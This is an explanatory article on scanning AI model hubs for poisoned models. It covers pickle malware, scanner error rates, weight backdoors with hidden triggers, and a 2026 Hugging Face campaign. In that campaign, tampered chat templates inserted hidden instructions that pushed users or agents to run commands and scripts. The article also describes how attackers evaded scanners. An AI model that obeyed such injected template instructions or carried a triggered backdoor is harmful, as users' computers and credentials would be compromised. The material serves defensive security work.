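# Detecting Poisoned AI Models: Scanners, Detection Rates and the Speed of Attackers

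## What a poisoned model is and how detection is measured

Model poisoning is tampering with an AI model's training data, or with the numbers that training produces, to give the model behaviour its users do not want. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular word, phrase or situation, called the trigger. An attacker can also hide harmful code or instructions in the files that come with a model, without changing the model itself.

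Either way, most victims use a model that someone else built, which they downloaded from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload or download models. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub, on 26 November 2026. That is too many to inspect by hand, so hubs and companies rely on scanners, which are tools that examine a model or its files and report whether they look tampered with. A scanner has to detect tampering often enough to be worth running, and before many people have downloaded the model.

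### What a user downloads

A downloaded model is a folder of files. Most of its size comes from the weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model does. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights. A configuration file lists the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar facts. The loading program needs this file to build the model's structure before it loads the weights, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that a model without a sound configuration file is often unusable, however good its weights. A language model's folder also contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes) and gives each one a number.

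Chat models also need a chat template, a small program that runs before every reply and turns the conversation into a single sequence, with markers for who is speaking. They need it because a language model can only continue a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two chat models that descend from the same base model but need different markers; either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. In GGUF, the usual format for models that people run on their own computers, the template is inside the model file, while other formats keep it in a separate text file.

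Some folders also contain code, because the standard software does not support the model's design. The software runs this code only if the user enables it, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises users who do so to specify the exact revision, since the code may have changed. Weights stored in pickle, an older Python format, can also run code when the file is opened. The safetensors format holds only numbers.

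Many people may handle a model before it reaches a user. A developer trains a base model on a huge body of text, fine-tunes it (trains it further for a task such as chat), and uploads the result. Other people download it and fine-tune it again, compress it, merge it with another model, or publish a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file of weight changes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces these family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original, and the other 128 all descended from two of those eighteen, one of which had many more descendants than the other. An attacker who tampered with the more prolific of the two could have reached a large part of the family without access to IBM's original.

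A user at the far end of such a tree often has little information about the model. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues counted had no documentation page. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes from its stated author and that nobody has altered it since.

### Code in the files, behaviour in the weights

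When Microsoft introduced its backdoor scanner, it distinguished tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code that turns those weights into answers. Tampered code is ordinary malware delivered with a model. When the victim loads the model, a program runs on the victim's machine. Security teams have decades of practice detecting this kind of attack. A scanner can search the file for calls that a model has no reason to make, or load the model on an isolated machine and monitor its behavior.

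Malicious instructions in a chat template also count as tampering with a model's files, although they are not malware in the usual sense. A tampered template can add text to the conversation that the user never sees, and even a model with clean weights will follow it. A check of the weights alone would therefore miss the attack.

A backdoor in the weights leaves no foreign code to find. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it as a conditional policy. If *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger, the model draws its answer from one of two distributions:

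- *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵗ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*
- *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵇ(*y* | *x*) otherwise

Here *p*ᵇ is the baseline behaviour, which looks like any other model's, and *p*ᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wants. People often call such a model a sleeper agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues list several ways a model can become poisoned. An attacker who controls the whole training run can upload the finished model to a hub. An attacker who controls only a few web pages can plant text there and wait for someone else's training run to collect it. Someone can also unknowingly fine-tune a model on poisoned data and upload the result.

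The definition also explains why ordinary testing does so badly, since a tester who never includes *T* sees only *p*ᵇ. Attackers pick triggers that normal users will not type by accident, because a backdoor that activates often gets noticed. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) observe in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that any reasonable collection of harmless prompts will therefore hardly overlap with the triggers. If a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it.

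Benchmark scores do not help with detection either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a backdoor called Back-Reveal that lowered its model's score on MT-Bench, a standard test of chat ability, by less than 1%, too little to raise suspicion.

A tester cannot practically try every possible trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and 32,000 tokens can form more than 3 × 10²² sequences of five. Testing them all at a million sequences a second would take about a billion years. The trigger may also be something other than a short string, such as a date, a language, permission to use a tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation.

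An expert also cannot read the weights as a programmer reads code. There may be no clean checkpoint to compare them with, and nobody has a reliable general method for working out what behaviour a suspicious pattern in the weights produces. Scanners for weights therefore have to look for indirect signs, and whether they are usable depends on their error rates.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Three quantities describe those errors. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of tampered models that a scanner flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged models that have been tampered with.

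A scanner's makers can measure the first two on a test set. Precision also depends on how rare tampering is among the models that the scanner meets. If *b* is the share of models that are tampered with (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If a hub has 3,000,000 models, 300 of them poisoned, a scanner with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% will flag 270 of the poisoned models and 59,994 of the 2,999,700 clean ones. Fewer than 1 in 200 of its alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, to check them all, and the 30 poisoned models the scanner missed would still be on the hub.

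Catching more poisoned models hardly changes this. If a scanner caught all 300, fewer than 1 in 200 of its alarms would still be correct, because clean models, which cause the false alarms, outnumber poisoned ones ten thousand to one. For half of its alarms to be correct, the scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one clean model in 11,000.

The same scanner may be good enough for a company. One that downloads 50 models can expect one false alarm, which someone can investigate in a morning. A clean result also cuts the chance that a given model is poisoned from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 98,000. False alarms are a problem for whoever has to act on them for the whole hub.

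The same arithmetic applies to real scans. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran four file scanners over 10,000 models. The scanners raised 565 flags between them, and the researchers' manual review found that only 8, or 1 in 71, were malicious. JFrog (2025), a security company, examined every model that Hugging Face then marked "unsafe" after checks for dangerous pickle files, and estimated that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog was launching a rival scanner and had an incentive to make existing ones look bad, but the share of false alarms it reported is lower than Ali and Case's. According to JFrog, Hugging Face had also marked more than 28,000 models as "suspicious", including some popular, legitimate ones, and users learned to ignore the label as a result.

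None of this shows up in test results, because test sets contain a far larger share of malicious models than any hub does. Ali and Case also compared scanners on a published set of 252 clean and 84 malicious models, a base rate of 25%. The table gives their results for three scanners that read files and for their own tool, ModelShield, which runs the model and monitors what it does. The last column uses the formula above to apply the same error rates to a hub where 1 model in 10,000 is malicious.

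| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89.3% | 6.3% | 82.4% | 0.14% |
| PickleScan | 94.0% | 6.3% | 83.2% | 0.15% |
| ModelAudit | 97.6% | 36.1% | 47.4% | 0.03% |
| ModelShield | 56.0% | 0% | 100% | unknown |

ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 clean models, but a scanner with a true false positive rate of 1.2% would do the same about one time in twenty. On the hub of three million models, that rate would produce about 36,000 false alarms. A test on a few hundred clean models therefore cannot show that a scanner's false positive rate is low enough for a hub of that size, even if the scanner raises no false alarms.

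Running two scanners and trusting only the alarms they share can reduce false alarms if the scanners make different mistakes. ModelScan and PickleScan, however, wrongly flagged the same 16 clean models. Both treat getattr, a common Python function that harmless models often use, as dangerous.

A detection rate depends on what counts as malicious. Of the 37 malicious models that ModelShield missed, 23 did nothing harmful when run, and most of those only printed a line of text. Excluding these 23 raises its detection rate from 56% to 77%. Detection rates are also hard to measure on real hubs because nobody knows how many tampered models a hub holds. Ali and Case could only hand-check the models that the four file scanners flagged, and ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 malicious models they found. This method leaves out any malicious model that every scanner misses, so detection rates from real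 hubs tend to be too high.

The detection rate also changes over time. An attacker can run a file through the public scanners before uploading it and change it until none of them flags it. An adaptive attacker, who knows how a scanner works and designs the tampering to evade it, can push the detection rate for new attacks far below the rate for old ones. The size of the drop depends on how quickly the scanner's makers respond.

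### The delays that make up the exposure window

The exposure window is how long people can download a tampered model before someone removes or blocks it. It has several parts, and a scanner can be quick at one and slow at another.

One delay is the time between the appearance of a new attack technique and a rule that catches it. Most file scanners rely on lists of dangerous functions and known file layouts, and somebody has to extend the lists whenever attackers find a new function or a software library adds a new way of loading files. Attackers also take time to adopt new techniques. The security company Pillar Security showed in July 2025 how to hide instructions in chat templates, and Düzgün found the method in real attacks on Hugging Face in November 2026, so defenders had 16 months' notice.

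Another delay, between upload and scan, is short. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that every change to a repository triggers a scan, which can take up to a few minutes. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* gives an interval of a few hours for the company's scans of public models.

The last interval runs from alarm to removal. When a file fails Hugging Face's malware scan, the site warns users and advises the owner to delete the file. If the owner is the attacker, that advice is of little use, and the model stays up until Hugging Face's staff act.

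Which delays matter depends on whether a rule already exists when the attacker uploads the model. If it does, the window is the wait for the scan plus the wait for removal. If no rule exists, the first scan finds nothing, and the window stays open until somebody writes the rule and scans the old files again, so the few minutes between upload and first scan are irrelevant.

Ali and Case found a model of this sort in March 2026. The attacker had disguised it as a version of Qwen, a well-known family of language models, and it gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. The attacker had used a packing method that earlier research had shown gets past hub scanners. The model was up for three days and downloaded 108 times, with no alarm from any of the platform's scanners, before ModelShield flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

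Papers on scanners usually report a different kind of speed, the time the tool takes per model. ModelShield's median is 12.3 seconds and PickleScan's is 0.07 seconds. This difference matters little compared with the three days in which the model was downloaded 108 times. At that rate, finishing the scan 12 seconds sooner would have prevented about 0.005 downloads, while catching the model a day sooner would have prevented about 36.

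Run time matters when it creates a queue. One copy of ModelShield scans about 4,900 models a day, so it would need almost two years to scan all of Hugging Face. A hundred copies would need a week, and the job starts again whenever a new rule requires rescanning old files. But the length of the queue depends on how much computing the hub pays for, and the exposure window already includes any delay from paying for too little.

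How long a malicious model stays up is also an imperfect measure of harm. In the summer of 2026, Ali and Case caught another malicious model within an hour of its upload, but it already had 126 downloads, more than the Qwen imitation had in three days. Downloads during that time measure harm better because they reflect both how long the model was up and how many people wanted it. They are still a rough measure because, as Düzgün points out, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and when an obscure model gets a hundred downloads in its first hour, some are probably automated.

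The count also stops when the hub removes the model, though existing copies remain. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched open-source software for 16,977 models that a public database had flagged as unsafe. It found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one project, and another 419 models that had been fine-tuned from flagged ones. Most of these may be harmless, given how many flags are false alarms. But harmful models can spread by the same routes, and neither a warning label nor removal from the hub affects copies already running elsewhere.

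People disagree about whether defenders can keep up, and most take one of three positions. Scanner companies tend to say that scanning is keeping up. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports four million models scanned, and four new detection modules since the company began working with Hugging Face in October 2024. Others think scanning is inherently behind, because attackers choose the trigger and, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, exhaustive testing for unknown triggers is impossible. A third group would focus on provenance, the record of who made a model and from what. *Sentry* (2025) takes this approach, using cryptographic signatures to authenticate models and datasets.

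## Commercial scanners for malicious code in model files

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face were pickle files. PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses pickle because it can save nearly any Python object, but that flexibility also allows files to contain harmful code. Commercial model scanners look mainly for this kind of code.

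### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle file is a program that Python runs to restore a saved object. Python runs it on a small virtual machine that reads one instruction at a time. Some instructions create simple values such as numbers. Others import a Python function by name, or call an imported function with arguments from the file. Harmless models also need to import and call functions. For example, a model file may use a PyTorch function that turns raw bytes into a grid of weights.

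The format lets a file import functions that models don't need, so an attacker can write a file that imports a function for running system commands. The command runs as soon as the victim loads the model. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

Some other formats carry similar risks. JFrog lists TensorFlow and Keras models, which can contain a Lambda layer, a step that runs whatever Python code its author wrote. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, describes the path that data takes through the model, and an attacker can add a hidden path that only certain inputs activate. GGUF files can run code while the model is in use, and the malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were in this format. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids the problem because its loader reads only numbers.

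### Forbidden lists, permitted lists and sandboxes

A static scanner reads the pickle program without running it. It unpacks the archive that PyTorch puts around its files, decodes the instructions of the program inside, and checks every function the program would import or call against a list.

Most scanners use a list of forbidden functions. PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on its hub, labels a file "dangerous" if it imports something on the list and "suspicious" if the import is unfamiliar. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, also uses a forbidden list. The security company Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that such a list can never be complete, because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. To demonstrate this, it uploaded a file with a dangerous import to a test page on Hugging Face, and the hub's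 scanners did not flag it.

A scanner with a permitted list blocks every function not on the list. This is practical because most popular models use the same few functions. Trail of Bits made a permitted list for its tool Fickling from 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's top repositories. The list includes only functions that cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, import anything further, or load another pickle. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, also has a permitted list and rejects any file that uses an unlisted function.

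A tool can also load the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what the file does. Kellas and colleagues tested all of these methods and their own system, PickleBall, on the 84 malicious and 252 clean models that Ali and Case later reused. PickleBall analyzes the source code of a model's library to identify which functions the library's models need, and permits only those. The table counts a model as flagged if a loader rejects it.

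| Tool | Method | Malicious models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 of 84 (89.3%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Sandbox with a forbidden list | 44 of 84 (52.4%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One permitted list | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

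ModelScan's nine misses show the weakness Trail of Bits described. Five of the models used functions that were not on ModelScan's list. Three fetched more content while loading, which a scanner cannot detect without running the file. The scan of the ninth stopped before the end of the file.

The sandbox missed nearly half of the malicious models because ModelTracer checks for only a few actions, such as starting a program or opening a network connection, and ignores reading and writing files. Ali and Case's ModelShield did only slightly better, detecting 56%. A sandbox also records only what happens in one run, which may not trigger malicious code that waits for a certain date or kind of machine.

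The permitted lists caught every malicious model but also refused many clean ones. All 95 clean models that PyTorch's loader refused came from four of the sixteen libraries in the test. Kellas and colleagues had deliberately chosen libraries with their own types of model, which a fixed list handles badly, so 37.7% is probably too high for models in general. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models, 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would refuse. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

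A false alarm from a loader stops the user from running the model, whereas a user can ignore a warning on a web page. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, therefore switched off PyTorch's protection in their code. Anyone who loads a flair model has to rely on the scanners on Hugging Face, whose pickle scanner warns about a harmless flair model with over a million downloads.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) uses this kind of behaviour to defend forbidden lists. It argues that strict permitted lists slow developers down and encourage them to disable security controls, so a forbidden list that a research team keeps up to date is the better compromise. JFrog sells such a list, but the flair case supports its point about developers. Whether the compromise is a good one depends on how fast the research team works.

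PickleBall is meant to avoid the dilemma. It writes a list for a library in a median of 14 seconds and only needs to write a new one when the library changes. Of the 51 models it refused, 44 were YOLO models, which detect objects in images, and most of those failed because their files used inconsistent names for the same functions. Better engineering could probably fix many of these failures. But users have to know which library a model belongs to, and the researchers had to edit the code of five of the sixteen libraries by hand before their analysis would work.

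Trail of Bits reports far better figures for Fickling, which caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of clean ones in the company's own test. The company made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean files, and an allowlist blocks such code almost by design. The 99% figure is more informative, but Trail of Bits does not say how many clean files it tested or whether any were among the 3,000 it used to write the list.

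A perfect score on 84 malicious models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, so the set contains few attacks that scanners tend to miss. Kellas and colleagues wrote the other two to get past scanners. *DITTO* (2026) presents a scanner that checks how a model uses each function. Its test set is larger, with 959 clean and 92 malicious models, but the malicious ones come from the PickleBall collection and earlier studies. Researchers have many more clean models to test on than in 2025, but hardly any more attacks.

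None of these tests includes an attack that uses only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues think an attacker might be able to build one by combining harmless functions in harmful ways, but they knew of no real case.

### Scanners as a company's gate

A company may want a scanner to pass or fail each model before it enters the company's internal library. Nice (2026) tested this use for SANS, a security training organisation, in *Detecting AI Pickling*. Nice built a controlled collection of clean and tampered models in three common pickle-based formats, using several families of high-risk instructions to insert harmful logic into the tampered ones.

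Four tools then examined the files without loading them: pickletools, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan. Python's own pickletools lists a file's instructions, and the user has to judge whether they are malicious. Fickling turns the instructions back into readable Python code and analyses it.

The tools could detect the inserted logic, but they disagreed in ways that would matter to a company. Some flagged too many clean models, and others missed tampered files in certain formats. Nice concludes that screening models with a single tool is brittle, especially as attackers keep changing their methods.

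Static scanners are vulnerable to differences between file formats. A scanner has to find the pickle program before it can read it, and each format stores the program differently. A scanner that looks in the wrong place will miss dangerous functions even if its list of them is complete.

The obvious way to cover one scanner's blind spots is to run several and reject a model if any of them flags it. This works if another scanner detects what the first one misses, but a false alarm from any scanner is then enough to reject a safe model. Hugging Face does something similar on a much larger scale.

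### Who scans what

Hugging Face describes its own two scanners as ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and a check of pickle imports, which is what PickleScan does. It added Protect AI's Guardian in October 2024 and JFrog's scanner in March 2025. Guardian is a commercial product based on ModelScan. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, acquired Protect AI in July 2025 and now sells Guardian as part of its Prisma AIRS product, as Cankurt notes in *Protect AI Guardian*.

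VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, has also begun working with Hugging Face and is adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan. This will bring the tools to more people, but it adds no independent check on models that the two tools already scan, because PickleScan's list has the same gaps wherever it runs.

The hub shows users the most severe label that any of its scanners gives. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested this with a handful of models. JFrog had joined the hub six months earlier with a promise to reduce false alarms, but both it and Protect AI flagged Keras models with harmless Lambda layers. The hub showed JFrog's label, "Unsafe", because it was the harsher of the two.

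The same researchers uploaded two malicious models in Skops, a format that none of the scanners supported. JFrog's result was "not a model", and the hub's overall label was "Safe". This seems worse than an ordinary miss, because "Safe" suggests that somebody has checked the file, whereas a missing label would tell users that nobody has. A handful of test models is too few to estimate an error rate, but even one shows that "Safe" may mean that no scanner could read the file.

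Real attackers have also got past Hugging Face's scanners. ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models on the site that contained malicious code but had no "unsafe" label. The company thought they were probably tests of a new method rather than a serious campaign.

Microsoft checks fewer models but gives some of them more attention. The AI security company HiddenLayer (2024) announced that Microsoft would use HiddenLayer's Model Scanner on a curated collection of models in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft says that it scans the "highest-visibility models" in Foundry, the Azure platform that offers this collection, before release and marks the scanned models on their information pages. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, its experts also examined the source code and attacked the system to look for weaknesses, which no hub could do for three million models.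 Microsoft also says that no scan can detect all malicious action, and that trust in a model should rest mainly on trust in its provider.

### What the vendors count

Vendors publish many figures, but few of them measure accuracy. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. If each of those models is one repository, Guardian had flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned.

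Guardian treats any code that a model can execute as a risk, whatever the code does, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This is a defensible rule for a bank that never wants a model to run code. But the rule also counts a harmless Lambda layer as an issue, so readers can't tell from the total of 352,000 issues how many attacks Guardian found or missed.

JFrog's scanner extracts the code, translates it back into readable form, and checks what it does before raising an alarm. In its analysis, JFrog found that 96% of existing "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face were wrong. The company advertises that its scanner removes 96% of the false alarms there, but the figure doesn't measure how many the scanner would remove. JFrog gives no detection rate for the scanner in the announcement.

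Palo Alto Networks' current product page, *AI Supply Chain Security*, gives figures for volume, formats and speed. The table compares the main figures.

| Company | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 4.47 million model versions scanned | Volume |
| Protect AI | 352,000 issues in 51,700 models | Alarms, including those for harmless code |
| Protect AI | 7.94 milliseconds per request | How fast it answers Hugging Face's requests |
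| Palo Alto Networks | More than 3 million artifacts "prescanned" | Volume |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 35 formats | Types of file it can read |
| Palo Alto Networks | Under 200 milliseconds | Response time |
| JFrog | More than 96% of "unsafe" labels wrong | False alarms from other scanners |
| Trail of Bits | 100% caught, 99% of clean files passed | Accuracy on its own test |

The response times are probably for looking up a stored result. A large model's files can take up many gigabytes, and even reading them from disk takes longer than eight milliseconds.

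Several of these products also advertise backdoor detection, which a buyer could easily take to include poisoned weights. Microsoft says its backdoor check looks for evidence of attacks such as code execution and network calls. Dang, a vice-president at HiddenLayer, describes the company's scanner in nearly the same words. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* describes a backdoor rule that looks for an extra data path in a model's architecture. A model with poisoned weights can have none of these signs, so it could pass all these checks.

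Microsoft also lists a check of layers and tensors (the grids of numbers that hold the weights) for "tampering or corruption", but gives no error rates for it. None of these vendors appears to publish a detection rate for poisoned weights in its commercial product. Microsoft's researchers have tested a scanner for hidden triggers, but the company presents that work as separate research and describes Foundry's scanning as a defence against malware.

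### How long flaws in scanners stay open

Researchers keep finding ways to bypass scanners. *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, a web page that compiles public security records, listed 58 flaws in PickleScan since the start of 2025. Exploit code was public for 54 of them.

PickleScan is popular and anyone can read its code, so it gets more scrutiny than a commercial scanner whose code is secret, and the 58 flaws found in it do not make it worse than its rivals. None of them appears in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. This is only mildly reassuring, because a malicious model that gets past a scanner sets off no alarm, and often nobody is there to report it.

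PickleScan's maintainers took 65 days to fix three critical flaws in the scanner, which gives some idea of how far defenders lag. JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, the maintainers fixed them on 2 September, and JFrog published its account on 2 December. Some of the flaws came from differences between how PickleScan and PyTorch read the same file, and another came from a gap in how PickleScan matched functions against its list.

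Hugging Face responded a little faster to a related problem in Diffusers, its library for running image generators, which has about seven million downloads a month. A safeguard in the library is meant to stop a model's repository from running code the user has not approved. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that the security company Zafran found ways around it.

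| Flaws | Reported | Fixed | Full account published | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in PickleScan | 29 June 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 65 |
| First two in Diffusers | 19 March 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 43 |

During those 65 days, a malicious file that used one of the PickleScan flaws could have stayed on Hugging Face without PickleScan labeling it "dangerous", though another scanner might have caught it. The period of exposure was longer than 65 days, because the flaws existed before JFrog found them and an attacker could have found them first.

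Researchers delay publishing the full details of a flaw to give users time to install the fix. This offers limited protection for open-source software, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. An attacker who followed PickleScan's updates could have learned of the flaws as early as 2 September, three months before a user who waited for JFrog's article.

Official records can also arrive late. GitLab's *GHSA-m7j5-r2p5-c39r* (2026), a security notice dated 2 February, describes a PickleScan flaw fixed in version 1.0.1. That version also fixed a more serious flaw, which did not receive a number in the public CVE catalogue until 10 June, according to VulDB's *picklescan up to 1.0.0 deserialization*. Many companies use CVE numbers to decide which software to update, and one that relied on them alone could have run the old version for four months longer than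 necessary.

PickleScan's maintainers have at least kept fixing the flaws that researchers report. Sonatype, a software security company, had earlier found four others. Version 0.0.23 fixed one of them, which OSV's *CVE-2025-1945* (2025) dates to 10 March 2025. But four flaws in the spring, three in the summer and more the next winter suggest that others remain. This is what one would expect from Trail of Bits' argument about forbidden lists, although a permitted list would not help with a file that the scanner fails to read properly.

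### Would safer formats solve the problem?

Many security researchers would rather get rid of pickle than keep improving scanners for it. Trail of Bits ends its pickle scanner announcement by advising developers to avoid pickle entirely. JFrog recommends safetensors instead, and Palo Alto Networks' scanner rejects pickle unless a customer approves it. Independent auditors have examined safetensors, whose design keeps code out of the weights file, which scanners that rely on lists of functions cannot guarantee.

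Many popular models are still available only as pickle files. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle model, and 21% had their models only in pickle. The pickle-only repositories had over 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

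Another 1.7 billion monthly downloads went to repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors. These figures do not show which file people used, so the number who loaded a pickle is probably much lower. Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle models were rising, however. The figures are more than a year and a half old, so the share may have changed.

Large language models are ahead of other models in adopting safe file formats. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 in one such format, safetensors. But people who fine-tune these models often upload an extra pickle file that records their training settings, so a fine-tuned version can include a risky file even when the original model did not.

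A safetensors file also does not make the rest of the repository safe. Palo Alto Networks' rules check for malicious configuration files that accompany safetensors weights, and the Diffusers flaws allowed code elsewhere in a repository to run. Users who switch to safetensors still need to control what else their software loads.

Safetensors also offers no protection against poisoned weights, because it stores whatever numbers it is given, and a backdoored model's numbers are as valid as any other model's. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned weights from the threats PickleBall defends against.

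## The malicious models found on Hugging Face in November 2026

On 27 November 2026, Düzgün reported five malicious GGUF models that had been available on Hugging Face for days. Three days earlier, JFrog had caught an AI agent uploading models that steal passwords and keys. Another security company, Pluto Security, had found fake Qwen2 models in the autumn that used their victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency. Hugging Face's scanners missed most of these models, and outsiders found them in each case. The published dates are good enough to estimate how long most of the models were available.

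### How a GGUF file can carry a hidden program

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the chat template. A second table gives the position of every tensor, and the weights come last. Düzgün explains that llama.cpp and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models, read only the parts of the file that the header and tables point to. They ignore any program attached after the last tensor, so the model loads and answers as usual, and the user gets no warning. This fails with safetensors, because its loader rejects any file that contains data beyond the header and the listed tensors.

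The attached program does nothing until somebody starts it. The chat template might contain a hidden instruction for the model to show the user a command that starts the program, or for an AI agent to run that command. llama.cpp and similar programs run templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the rest of the computer. These attackers did not need to break out of it, because their templates only added sentences to the conversation and they relied on the user or the agent to run the command.

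Researchers had already tested this second half of the method. Besides Pillar Security's demonstration in July 2025, Düzgün cites Fogel and colleagues (2026), who tried poisoned templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. Some of their templates stayed dormant until a certain phrase appeared, and some took over an agent's use of tools. Nobody seems to have reported before that an attacker attached a program to a model file and changed the template days later.

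### Two accounts and five models

The main campaign came from Mir2k, an account opened on 22 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories that day and left 12 of them empty. The empty ones had names such as Qwen4-27B. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) suggests that the attacker may have been preparing to fill them when real models with those names came out.

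The other two repositories received models on 22 and 24 November. Both were "uncensored" versions of existing models, altered to refuse fewer requests. Each file also contained ollie, an 11.47 MB Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how ollie steals passwords saved in browsers, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, and can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. It mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It also marks itself as critical to Windows, so ending it crashes the machine.

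At first the templates in both files were clean. On 26 November the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract ollie from the model file and start it. About nine hours later the attacker replaced the templates again. The earlier command worked only if the model file was in one particular folder, while the new one searched all of the user's folders.

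An account called timdedid ran a separate, simpler campaign with three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model aimed at people who work in security. These files had no program attached. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown outside the campaign.

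The timeline below combines these accounts with *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), which gives the upload dates and a later download count.

| Date in November | Event | Total downloads of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid uploads three copies of one model | |
| 22 | Mir2k opens its account and uploads a model | |
| 24 | Mir2k uploads another model | |
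| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates, twice; Düzgün scans the hub | 1,502 |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with all five models still online | 2,428 |
| 28 | Hugging Face has disabled all five | 2,807 |

The Mir2k model from 22 November was available for five or six days, four with a clean template and one or two with the malicious one. The model from 24 November was up for three or four days, two of them with a clean template. The timdedid models were up for five to seven days, apparently with the malicious template throughout. The sources mostly give days rather than hours, so any of these figures could be off by most of a day.

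People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received ollie without the command that starts it. There were probably about a thousand such downloads. The five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan, and the timdedid models had only 482 a day later, so at least 1,020 of the downloads were of Mir2k models. Some of these may have come on the 26th, after the template changed. Anyone who had pinned the version they first downloaded would not have received the new template.

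The attached program was in the files from the start, when the template was still clean. A scanner that compared the length of the file with the end of the last tensor could therefore have caught the first model four days before its template could do any harm.

### Why the scanners raised no alarm

According to Faisal, neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the files when Düzgün tested them. The files contained no pickle, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine. Antivirus programs look largely for known patterns of bytes, and in one of the Mir2k files the attacker had compressed ollie, which removed those patterns. In the other file ollie was uncompressed, but half a megabyte of filler followed it, so a tool that reads only the last few kilobytes would miss it.

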